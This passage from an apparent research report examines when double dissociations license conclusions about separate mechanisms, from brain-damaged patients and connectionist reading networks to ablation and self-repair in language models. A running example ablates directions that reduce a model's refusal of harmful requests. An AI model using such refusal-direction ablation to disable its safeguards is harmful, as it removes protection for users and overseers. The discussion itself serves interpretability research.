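As $p$ grows, this score rises until $p = 0.5$ and then falls. If the task II score depends only on $p$ and keeps rising, the two tasks show a reversed association, even though $p$ completely determines the strength of both processes. A reversed association can therefore show that there is more than one process without showing that damage could affect one and spare the other.

Having two measures also matters. Henson warns that a crossover between two experimental factors on a single measure is uninformative if both the processes and their mapping to the score can be nonlinear. A study that recorded only refusal rates for two kinds of request under two kinds of lesion would have this weakness. Two measures that are not monotonically related to each other give stronger evidence, assuming only that each measure is itself monotonic.

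### How large must a gap be?

So far the scores have been exact, but a patient who takes the same test twice rarely gets the same score. The conventional criteria for a dissociation handle this badly because they depend on which side of a cutoff each score falls. Crawford and Garthwaite (2006), in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients whose deficits on two tasks were exactly equal. In the worst scenario, 55.1% of them met the conventional criteria for a classical or strong dissociation.

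The remedy that Crawford and other colleagues had proposed in 2003 was to test the difference between the tasks directly. An examiner first converts each score to a $z$ score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a reference group, and then asks how unusual the difference is in that group. If the group's averages, spreads and correlation $r$ are known exactly, and its scores are normally distributed, the test statistic is

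$$D = \frac{z_I - z_{II}}{\sqrt{2 - 2r}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference. It shrinks as the correlation between the two tasks rises, which makes a gap of any given size more surprising. Tests used in practice also adjust for small reference groups.

Bates and colleagues found in Rome that patients' scores for naming objects and naming actions had a correlation of 0.84, which makes the denominator about 0.57. Fewer than 1 patient in 100 would have a gap of at least 1.5 standard deviations between those two scores. They found a correlation of only 0.21 between two tests of neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. That makes the denominator about 1.26, and about 23 patients in 100 would have a gap that large.

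The correlation between two tasks also affects how many patients in a group show a dissociation. Bates and colleagues counted patients who were at least one standard deviation below average on one naming task and above average on the other. If naming objects and naming actions were uncorrelated, about 40 of the 157 patients should have met this definition, but only five did. Understanding and repeating sentences had a correlation of 0.35, and 31 of 130 patients showed a dissociation between them, close to the 33 expected with no correlation.

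A low correlation between two tests may mean that they measure separate abilities, but it may also mean that one test is unreliable and so produces many dissociations by chance. When two tests are highly correlated, a fixed cutoff can miss a patient whose scores are each unremarkable but almost never occur together. We therefore can't conclude that naming objects and naming actions rarely dissociate while the two sentence tasks often do. Bates and colleagues suggest plotting the two scores against each other, drawing an ellipse that should contain, say, 90% of the reference group, and looking closely at anyone outside it.

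They also warn against using healthy people as the reference group when healthy people rarely make errors, because scores that are all close to 100% show almost nothing about how damage affects the two tasks.

Better tests still miss cases. Crawford and Garthwaite found that the power to detect a strong or classical dissociation was generally low to moderate, although it was better when either kind counted. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes dropping the distinction. It argues that a significant difference between the tasks is the only logically necessary requirement, and its simulations show that relying on this alone increases power. That seems right for deciding whether one patient has a dissociation, but it does not exclude a resource artifact, because cases A and B in the first table could both have highly significant gaps between their scores. To exclude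 the artifact, an examiner still has to compare the patients on each task.

### Designing a study of a language model

Suppose a researcher thinks that ablating direction X damages a model's recognition of harm, and that ablating direction Y damages its ability to act on that recognition. Task I is to refuse harmful requests, and task II is to say whether a request could cause harm. After ablating Y, the model refuses far fewer harmful requests but still answers the question about harm correctly. This is a single dissociation, and it could arise simply because refusing is the harder task. (Reading harmfulness from the activations with a probe may be easier still.)

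A model has a great advantage over a patient here, because the researcher can choose how severe the damage is. The full ablation from earlier in the report becomes a partial one with the addition of a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, v v^{\top} h$$

A researcher who tests only one strength gets a single row of a table like the first one in this section and cannot tell whether the two curves cross at other strengths. Testing five or ten strengths for each direction would reveal most crossings.

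The tasks should also be equally difficult, and equal accuracy in the undamaged model is not enough to establish this. In Bullinaria's network, items that were all correct before the damage were correct by very different margins. For a language model, the researcher can measure something similar by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong responses. A request that the model refuses with a probability of 0.99 has a larger margin than one that it refuses with a probability of 0.6. The researcher can also add random noise to all the activations and select questions and requests on which performance declines at about the same rate. Guessing gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time, so a score of 50 on task II may mean complete failure, while a model that has stopped refusing scores 0 on task I. Finally, the two sets of requests should be about equally familiar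 to the model, or the study may confuse frequency with mechanism, as Marchman's did.

Nobody knows how much of the supposed resource an ablation removes. Allen and Cocchini's *performance/performance curve* avoids this problem by plotting the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point for each strength of ablation. If X and Y both deplete a single resource, and neither score falls as that resource increases, all the points will lie on one rising path, apart from noise. If X and Y deplete different resources, their points may form two separate paths.

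Testing each ablation at several strengths can reveal a crossover that testing at one strength would miss. Suppose that at some strength, ablation X leaves scores of 60 on task I and 80 on task II, while ablation Y leaves 60 and 50. There is no crossover because the two are tied on task I. The researcher then increases the strength of X, and its scores drop to 50 and 75. Y now scores 10 points higher than X on task I, and X scores 25 points higher than Y on task II, so the crossover condition holds.

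That 10-point difference could easily be noise if the researcher used 100 requests for each score, because the margin of error on a difference of this size would be about 13 or 14 points. With 1,000 requests for each score, the margin is a little over 4 points. The difference between X and Y has to exceed its margin of error on both tasks, and a clear difference on task II cannot make up for a doubtful one on task I.

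Besides sampling error, chance differences can arise because almost any ablation will hurt some tasks more than others. The researcher therefore needs a comparison group, like the hospital patients in Rome. One option is to ablate several hundred random directions, adjusting the strength until the overall damage is similar, and record both task scores each time. The spread of the gaps between the two scores, and the correlation between them, show how unusual the results for X and Y are. If the random ablations barely affect either task, they are as uninformative as healthy people who score 100%, and the researcher needs stronger ones.

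The researcher should also ablate X and Y in the same way, because Bullinaria obtained his crossover by mixing two types of damage in a network with no separate parts for the two kinds of item. If the researcher found X and Y by searching, the final test should use requests that were not part of the search, because at the usual 5% threshold, a search through 1,000 components would turn up about 50 apparent dissociations even if none were real.

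## Can a system without modules produce a double dissociation?

A crossover rules out a single resource, but neuropsychologists have often wanted to draw the stronger conclusion that each task has its own component. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a simulated reader that produces a crossover without such components.

They were trying to explain deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as reading "river" as "ocean". These patients also find concrete words such as "table" much easier than abstract words such as "justice". KF, the man who often failed to repeat even two digits, read 73% of concrete words and 14% of abstract words correctly. Another patient, PW, read 67% and 13%.

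The only exception Plaut and Shallice knew of was CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. He failed to read "milk" and "tree" but read "applause", "evidence" and "inferior". PW did better than CAV on concrete words, and CAV did better than PW on abstract ones, so the pair meets the crossover condition. Some researchers took this contrast as evidence that concrete and abstract nouns have separate modules. McClelland and Lupyan reject that inference in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*.

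### A network that reads through meaning

Plaut and Shallice's network goes from letters to meaning and then from meaning to sound. In the first stage, a direct pathway runs from 32 units that represent letters, through 10 intermediate units, to 98 units that represent features of meaning, such as "has legs", "found in woods" or "relates to money". The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 *clean-up units*. If the direct pathway produces a pattern close to the meaning of "deer" but slightly wrong, this loop pulls it towards the exact pattern the network learned.

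The network learned 40 words in 20 pairs. Each pair had one concrete and one abstract word that differed by a single letter, as in "tart" and "tact", "rope" and "role", or "flea" and "plea". The two kinds of word were also about equally distinctive in sound, but Plaut and Shallice gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 semantic features and the abstract words only 4.7.

They chose the features by hand and do not claim to have captured what the words mean. But an earlier study by Jones gives some independent support for the difference in the number of features. It found a correlation of 0.88 between how easily people can picture what a word refers to and how easily they can state facts about it.

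After training, the network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed a randomly chosen share of the connections at one location. They repeated this 50 times for each location and severity and averaged the results. The results for two of these lesions appear below with those of the two patients.

| Case | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| PW | 67% | 13% |
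| CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Network without 70% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The two lesions meet the crossover condition, as the patients do. After damage to the direct pathway, the network read concrete words better than abstract ones, by an average of 22 points across the severities that Plaut and Shallice analyzed. Damage to the clean-up loop made little difference to relative performance on the two kinds of word until it removed at least half of the connections, and then the network read abstract words better. This fits what little they knew about CAV. His reading disorder was severe at first, and he also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, which suggests damage to his processing of word meaning and not just to reading.

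### Why the two lesions have opposite effects

A concrete word switches on many features, which send strong signals to the clean-up units. If damage to the direct pathway distorts the pattern it delivers, the loop can often repair it. An abstract word switches on only a few features, so it is supported less by the loop and depends more on the direct pathway. Damage to that pathway therefore impairs abstract words most.

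Mild damage to the loop reduces support for both concrete and abstract words, and neither gains an advantage. Severe damage leaves most concrete words without the correction they rely on, but the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words by itself.

Plaut and Shallice checked this account by examining the clean-up units in the undamaged network. When the network read concrete words, most of these units went close to fully on or fully off. With abstract words, they tended to stay near the middle and so contributed less. However, the patterns for concrete words reflected meaning better at every point, even before the loop had any influence, when one might expect abstract words to have the advantage if they depend more on the direct pathway. The evidence is therefore good for the account's claim about the loop but weaker for its claim about the direct pathway.

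All 40 words use both pathways. Someone who had only the scores might infer one component for concrete words and another for abstract words, but the actual division is between a route from spelling to meaning and a loop that corrects meanings. Chater and Ganis had warned about this kind of mistake, arguing that the modules a double dissociation suggests may be unrelated to the modules a system really has.

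### The same effect in two lines of arithmetic

The same thing happens in the system that Davies describes, where two tasks share two components but rely on them unequally. Suppose the components' strengths, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are both 1 before any damage:

$$\text{Task I} = 0.9\,c_1 + 0.1\,c_2, \qquad \text{Task II} = 0.1\,c_1 + 0.9\,c_2$$

| Damage | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
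| Component 1 halved | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Component 2 halved | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The crossover condition holds with a wide margin, and the weights don't even have to be so lopsided. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, halving component 1 gives 0.70 and 0.80, and halving component 2 gives the reverse. In general, if each task gives its main component a weight of $w$ and the damage removes a fraction $\delta$ of one component, the gap between the two scores is

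$$\delta\,(2w - 1)$$

Any $w$ above 0.5 produces a crossover if the measurements are precise enough to detect it. The examiner also can't infer $w$ from the size of the gap without knowing how severe the damage is. A gap of 0.4 could mean that half of a component is gone and $w$ is 0.9, or that the whole component is gone and $w$ is 0.7.

If each component served only one task, halving component 1 would leave scores of 0.50 and 1.00 instead of 0.55 and 0.95. The spared task can therefore distinguish the two systems in principle, because only dedicated components would leave it unimpaired. But the difference is hard to detect, because a patient with a true success rate of 95% will get every item right on a 20-item test more than a third of the time.

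### Do double dissociations disappear in larger networks?

Plaut and Shallice's network has distinct pathways. Early demonstrations that a network without them could also produce a double dissociation used very small networks. Shallice was unimpressed by these because single units had too much influence in them. In 1988 he wrote that nobody had yet suggested that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation in a "properly distributed network", meaning one in which no single unit or connection has much influence.

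Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, show that a small network can produce a misleading double dissociation. Theirs had 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units. For 224 of the 256 possible inputs, the ordinary items, the network had to copy the input. For the other 32, the exceptions, which began with four identical binary digits, it had to copy the first five digits and flip the last three. Removing one connection caused errors on 50% of the exceptions and only 0.4% of the ordinary items. Removing another caused errors on 41.5% of the ordinary items and none of the exceptions.

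The result looks like a dramatic double dissociation, even though a single connection is hardly a mechanism for handling exceptions. Although the network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, some of its parts still had an outsized influence on the output. In Bullinaria and Chater's view, those parts performed no identifiable function on their own.

Bullinaria later proposed a way to check for this problem. It compares each hidden unit's contribution to an output unit with the total that the output unit receives:

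$$C_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to output unit $i$. Suppose the total is 3, from one contribution of 9 and others that add up to −6. The large contribution has a ratio of 3, and losing it would turn a confident "yes" into a confident "no". If the same total came from 100 contributions of 0.03, losing any one would hardly matter. Bullinaria compared two networks trained on the same task. Many ratios were far above 1 in the network with 30 hidden units, but very few exceeded 1 in the network with 100. He concludes that a safe network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

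In a 1995 paper, Bullinaria and Chater reported that the apparent double dissociations faded as networks grew, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items survived best. This happened whether they removed units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added noise. Bullinaria later had to qualify this conclusion because he obtained a crossover by balancing frequency against regularity and using two types of damage. The remaining, narrower claim is that random damage to a large, uniform network produces a dissociation in only one direction when other factors are controlled.

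Random damage is also a poor way to find modules that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units with one 100-unit module for long division and another for long multiplication. A lesion that removes 10 units at random will miss the multiplication module entirely about 5% of the time. If it removes 50 units, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million. A researcher could make thousands of lesions of that size without seeing a clean dissociation. Strokes may be more likely to reveal modules because they destroy neighboring tissue, and cells with a common function may lie close together in the brain.

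McClelland and Lupyan instead produced a crossover by impairing networks before they learned. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to form the past tense of English verbs. One network lost 80% of its connections before training and got 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of irregular ones. Another kept all its connections, but 60% of its regular training examples lacked the "-ed" type of ending, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing it. That network scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on irregular ones.

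McClelland and Lupyan don't defend this as a realistic model of any child. They expect a real hearing problem would also affect some irregular verbs, which would make the contrast less extreme. But the second network had no damaged part, so its errors came entirely from its training examples. When two networks were trained differently, a crossover between them may not be evidence of how either is organized.

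### What counts as a module?

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, argues that the reading network produces its double dissociation even though it has "no separable components". Bullinaria, in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, thinks the apparent conflict with Bullinaria and Chater is only a disagreement about terminology. He accepts that the two lesion sites are not modules in the conventional sense, and attributes the double dissociation to differences in how much each site contributes to each kind of word.

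The terminology is confused. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules are innate, hard-wired and sealed off from most information elsewhere in the mind, while the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart once defined the term in a way that requires none of those properties. Davies compares the general notion to modular furniture, in which each piece contributes somewhat independently to the whole. Bullinaria would prefer researchers to avoid the word and describe what their models do.

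A module can be defined as a component that damage can impair independently and that serves only some tasks. Plaut and Shallice damaged the direct pathway and the clean-up loop separately, but both serve both kinds of word, so they meet only the first condition. Saying that the network has "no separable components" is therefore accurate only if "component" means a part devoted to one kind of word.

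An example from Shallice, recounted by Bullinaria, challenges the other half of the definition. The visual cortex is laid out like a map of the visual field, the area a person can see without moving their eyes. An injury at one point might leave one patient blind to objects at the upper left, while an injury at another point might leave a second patient blind to objects at the lower right. Each patient can see where the other cannot, so "seeing at the upper left" and "seeing at the lower right" doubly dissociate.

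In this case, the two tasks do depend on different tissue. However, the map has no natural boundaries, so a researcher could divide it into any number of regions and find a double dissociation between any two that are far enough apart. Under a strict reading of the definition, every patch of the map would be a module. Bullinaria suggests that meanings may have a similar layout in the brain, in which case a local injury could impair one category of words more than another even without a module for each category.

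### When equal lesions have different effects

The scores for the reading network are averages over 50 lesions, whereas a neuropsychologist often has only one patient of each kind. Plaut therefore looked at individual lesions of equal size. Most lesions to the direct pathway impaired reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and most lesions to the clean-up loop did the reverse, but random damage at either location could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have damage to the same pathway and differ only in which connections they lost.

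Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, draw a similar lesson from another network with a single mechanism. They argue that its apparent double dissociations are the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose equal injuries affect tasks I and II equally on average, but the gap between the scores varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 would score at least 20 points worse on task I, and about 23 at least 20 points worse on task II. Bullinaria notes that the clearest dissociations are the best known, so these patients are the most likely to become well known.

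CAV could be a case of this kind. By 1987 researchers had described more than 30 people with deep dyslexia, but CAV was the only patient Plaut and Shallice knew of with the opposite pattern. He may have had unusual damage to the direct pathway and none to anything like a clean-up loop. He also did better with abstract words on a second task, matching words to pictures, which is some evidence against this explanation but can't rule it out.

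Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether the result depends on the complexity of Plaut and Shallice's design. Their network has no hidden layer and no separate clean-up units. Letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, which connect to one another. They trained 10 versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made 10 copies of each version, and removed 10% to 80% of either the letter-to-meaning connections or the connections among meaning units. This gave 100 simulated patients at each level of damage.

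Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete words in most networks, but at every level of damage some networks showed the reverse. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single location. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more. They interpret this as a division of labor that developed during training, with those connections specializing in concrete words.

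The first result supports Plaut's point about individual lesions, but the test was lenient. It was based only on which kind of word each network did worse on, and a resource artifact can produce such a difference. It also didn't include a check of whether the difference in any one network was larger than chance would produce.

The second result has a measurement problem. Malharin and colleagues scored each network by the distance between the meaning it produced and the correct one, not by how many words it read. If damage switched every feature off, a word with 18 features would be about 4.2 units from its target, and a word with 5 features only 2.2. Concrete words would then appear more impaired even though the network had lost both meanings completely. This effect may account for part of the apparent specialization.

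### What a crossover still establishes

Chater argues that these are instances of a general problem. In one of his examples, one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical difference, and nobody would conclude from the allergies that people have a separate system for each.

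In his other example, people usually do both tasks the same way. They stand up and use their dominant hand to write on a blackboard or pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can no longer write properly but can pick fruit with the other hand. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The two tasks have back-ups for different injuries, which is enough to produce a double dissociation.

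A reliable crossover therefore supports only the conclusion that the system has at least two parts that damage can affect separately, or at least two ways of going wrong, and that the two tasks do not depend on them equally. This dependence includes any back-up strategies, because the conclusion concerns performance after the damage rather than how people normally do the task. The crossover does not establish whether either part serves only one task.

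Stronger damage can help show whether a component is dedicated to one task. If component 1 contributes a tenth of task II, removing it completely will lower the task II score from 1.00 to 0.90, whereas removing a component dedicated to task I would have no effect on task II. The reading network fails this test, since its heaviest clean-up lesion left only 42.7% of abstract words correct. The two patients fail it too. PW missed a third of the concrete words and CAV missed nearly half of the abstract ones, so neither had a spared ability in the strict sense, and their scores were not strong evidence for a component devoted to each kind of word.

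Other double dissociations are harder to explain without separate mechanisms. Bullinaria describes two patients, KT and WB. KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular ones, while WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. When Bullinaria damaged his reading networks, which use a single route from print to sound, they reproduced KT's problem but not WB's. These networks lose regular patterns last. Damage severe enough to stop one reading "wint", an invented word that follows the regular pattern, should therefore already have stopped it reading "pint", which is irregular.

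WB's scores are therefore evidence against that family of networks, although a different network might still explain them. Davies thinks the main contribution of such simulations is to add rival explanations that a theory of separate modules must improve on. Bullinaria and Chater agree that researchers must settle each case by building the rival model and damaging it.

The same caution applies to the researcher who ablated directions X and Y in a language model. If ablating X mainly reduces refusals and ablating Y mainly impairs answers to the question about harm, then refusing depends more on X, and judging harm depends more on Y. To show that the model judges harm without using X at all, the researcher would have to remove X completely and find that the answers about harm stay the same, including on questions the model only just gets right.

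## Does the logic carry over when the lesion is an ablation in a language model?

Unlike the tissue removed from HM's brain, an ablated part of a language model can be restored exactly. A researcher can repeat the ablation and then make a different one in the same model, so both halves of a double dissociation can come from one system. The assumption of universality therefore matters only when the researcher generalizes to other models. The assumption of subtractivity also looks safe, because nothing regrows in a model with fixed weights.

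An ablation is in some ways harder to interpret than a stroke. The researcher has to decide what replaces the missing part, and other parts of the model may make up for the loss within a single reply. The failure the researcher wants to explain also existed before the ablation.

### What replaces the missing part?

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. A researcher can ablate any of these, but the later layers still need numbers in place of the ones the ablated part supplied.

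Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One of its heads outputs 5 for positive reviews and 3 for negative ones, and the later layers classify a review as positive if that output is above 4 and negative if it is below 4. *Zero ablation* sets the head's output to 0. Because 0 is below 4, the model then labels every review negative rather than guessing. Its score drops from 100% to 0% on positive reviews and stays at 100% on negative ones. The apparent dissociation between recognizing praise and recognizing criticism is entirely due to the choice of 0.

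As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, which is 4 if half of the reviews are positive. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

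Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, the term that depends on the review.

A formula in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts different replacement values $v$ on one scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

For the film reviews, the midpoint $m$ between the two normal outputs is 4, and the gap $\Delta$ between them is 2. A real negative review has a dose of 1, a real positive review has a dose of −1, and mean ablation has a dose of 0. Zero ablation has a dose of 4, which is far outside the normal range.

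Mean ablation has its own problems. It deletes only information that varies across the reference set, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If the reference set is film reviews, it removes the sentiment but keeps the fact that the text is a film review. If the set mixes reviews and recipes, it removes some of both kinds of information. The average may also be a value the head never outputs, like the 4 in the example, where the head outputs 3 or 5. If other heads still signal strong praise while this one is neutral, the later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training.

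*Resample ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on another text. This avoids impossible values, but the copied output can still conflict with the model's other activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes replacing the output with a constant chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible.

Zero ablation is sometimes gentler than mean ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image-recognition networks, setting features to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. One likely reason is that many features in these networks are off most of the time, so zero is a normal value for them.

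Removing a direction, $h \leftarrow h - v v^{\top} h$, is a form of zero ablation. If film reviews lie at 3 and 5 along a sentiment direction, this moves them all to 0. A researcher who wants to move them to the average activation $\bar{h}$ along that direction can use

$$h \leftarrow h - v v^{\top}(h - \bar{h})$$

Even then, the ablation can have a side effect, because language models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along the sentiment direction and 4 along everything else, which gives it a length of 5. If the researcher removes the sentiment component, the length drops to 4, and rescaling it to 5 increases everything else by a quarter. This might change the model's performance on a task that has nothing to do with sentiment.

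### Self-repair

A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In one small model, researchers identified attention heads that copy this name to the output. When they ablated these heads, backup heads did some of the copying, and heads that had been suppressing the name suppressed it less. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*.

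*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show why self-repair is a problem for ablation. A part of the system receives an input $u$ and passes it on unchanged, so $x = u$. A later part adds something to it:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In the self-repairing version, the later part's output $f$ is 0 as long as the first part's output $x$ equals $u$, and $u$ otherwise. If $u$ is 3, the first part supplies the whole output of 3. When a researcher sets $x$ to 0, the later part supplies the 3 instead, so the output does not change. In a different version, the later part always cancels the first, so $f = -x$ and the output is always 0. Ablating the first part again changes nothing, but here the first part never influenced the output. A researcher who looks only at the output can't tell from the lack of an effect whether the first part supplied the whole output or had no influence on it.

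In real models, the compensation is usually partial and has several sources. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one by one, ten *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from a model with 410 million parameters. As the retrieval heads disappeared, the backup heads contributed more, and the effect of the *copy-suppression heads*, which work against repeating earlier text, fell almost to zero.

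Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retrieval heads contribute +10 to the right answer, the suppression heads −4 and the backup heads 0, for a total of 6. Ablating the retrieval heads changes the three contributions to 0, 0 and +3. The total falls by only 3, although the retrieval heads had supplied all of the support for the answer. Only the backup heads replaced any of that support, contributing 3. The other 4 points of apparent repair came from the suppression heads, which no longer had anything to suppress.

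This second effect could be large. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites Oskin's measurements in 18 models, where the contributions opposing the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as those supporting it.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The backup heads hardly responded, and the copy-suppression heads increased their contribution. The backup response therefore depends on more than whether a backup head still receives the retrieval heads' output. Cutting a path and removing a whole head are different lesions, and the results of one can't be substituted for the results of the other.

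Self-repair is consistent with subtractivity, since the backup heads were already in the intact model. It is like Chater's example of a person with an injured hand who picks fruit with the other one. But it weakens any argument from a spared task. If ablating a head leaves a model's summaries intact, summarizing may not use that head, or it may have a better backup than the impaired task does.

A researcher can check for this by measuring whether the contributions of other parts change after the ablation. Gong and colleagues have also checked for it by removing the main parts first and then looking for components whose ablation now does more damage than before.

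### Giving language models aphasia

In 2026 several groups damaged language models and tested them for symptoms of aphasia. These studies are a good test of the method because neuropsychologists know more about what dissociations look like in language than in any other area.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters from three families. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time by setting a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero. Each layer has seven of these matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, such as made-up words, missing function words and repetition.

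The damaged models' outputs had little in common with texts from people with aphasia. The models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% of the human texts, and their meaning was unclear in 14.4% of outputs, compared with 45.2% of the human texts. In a smaller set that human experts had scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the pattern of a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

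Damage to the feed-forward part caused slightly more symptoms than damage to attention (1.445 per response compared with 1.350). The mix of symptoms also differed by 3.73 percentage points on a measure that combines all of them. Roll and colleagues found that feed-forward damage led more often to vague or off-topic text, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the sounds of words. The contrast persisted when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms and replaced weights with their mean instead of zero.

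This is good evidence that the two parts do different things, but it doesn't show a crossover. A crossover would require attention damage to cause more of some symptom than feed-forward damage does, not just a larger share of a smaller total. The combined distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, and nearly all of it comes from six symptoms that were more common after feed-forward damage. Attention damage can therefore exceed feed-forward damage on any other symptom by at most about 0.75 points. The excess could be larger for complete ablations, where the combined distance was 8.05 points.

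The effect of a lesion also depends on the model's size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast reappeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Either self-repair or redundancy could explain this.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) took the opposite approach and searched for lesions that would produce a chosen syndrome. The targets were aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). Each of 11 models told the story of Cinderella and explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search ablated each head alone and used a classifier, trained mainly on patients' speech, to rank the heads by how far this moved the answer towards the target. It then added heads to the ablation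 in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, and restored any that weren't needed.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, but follow-up tests gave evidence against separate mechanisms. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. When the lesioned models answered new prompts, only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the targeted type. The median score on questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15, so the lesions did lasting damage even though the targeted syndrome rarely appeared beyond the prompt used in the search. Without the new prompts, the study would have appeared to locate two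 syndromes in most of the 11 models.

A random control was equally useful for judging whether a lesion had been reversed. Removing the direction for a lesion's syndrome from the model's activations produced an answer that no longer resembled the syndrome for 53 of the 54 lesions. Nearly all of those 53 answers were scrambled text, so the model had not recovered. Removing a random direction also eliminated the resemblance for 50 or 51 lesions.

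Steering worked better than lesions on new prompts. After steering towards Broca's aphasia, experts labeled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like. After steering towards Wernicke's, they labeled 13 of 77 answers Broca-like and 44 Wernicke-like. This looks like a crossover, but each answer got only one label, so more answers with one label left fewer for the other. A single kind of disturbance might make answers Wernicke-like when it is mild and Broca-like when it is severe, and the proof behind the crossover condition doesn't cover scores that rise and then fall.

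The two directions were very similar, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. Better evidence that they differ comes from removing what the Wernicke direction shares with aphasia in general. The remainder still made the classifier favor Wernicke's aphasia in all 22 combinations of model and task.

### Using patients as a reference

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared damaged models with damaged brains more directly. They used a model with 13 billion parameters that can name pictures, and multiplied weights in one of its 40 layers by random noise:

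$$w' = w(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They varied the layer, the share of units affected and the noise level $\sigma$. Moderate damage mostly caused errors of meaning and unrelated words, while severe damage often resulted in no answer.

Fridriksson and colleagues built a statistical model that uses the kinds of error a person makes to predict where their brain is damaged. They built it from the records of 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They then gave it the language model's errors and compared the predicted damage with the actual damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The prediction matched these patients more closely than five random patients in 67.1% of conditions for naming and 68.3% for sentence completion.

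This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the language model's errors determine both the predicted damage and the choice of the five patients, and the statistical model had been trained on those same patients. Randomly generated error rates would probably also beat the random-patient comparison, so the study needed them as a control. The same problem affects its finding that errors of meaning and errors of sound point to different brain pathways, because the statistical model learned that link from patients and would apply it to errors from any source.

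*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, is more convincing. It tested whether the damaged model and 88 patients make the same kinds of error on the same pictures. The model produces words from pieces of text and has no stage that assembles sounds, so the researchers predicted that its errors of meaning would match the patients' but that two kinds of sound-related error would not. Across 175 pictures, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08 for the two sound-related categories, neither of them significant, and 0.32 to 0.50 for the six other response categories.

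The result is informative because the prediction could have failed, although the gap between 0.32 and 0.11 is statistically borderline with 175 pictures. The result also supports the claim that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages, but it is not evidence that the language model has two separable parts.

The table shows how far the four studies used the safeguards that a dissociation needs.

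| Study | Several strengths of damage | Random comparison | Crossover between lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll and colleagues | Four | Shuffled component labels, repeated random lesions | Not tested |
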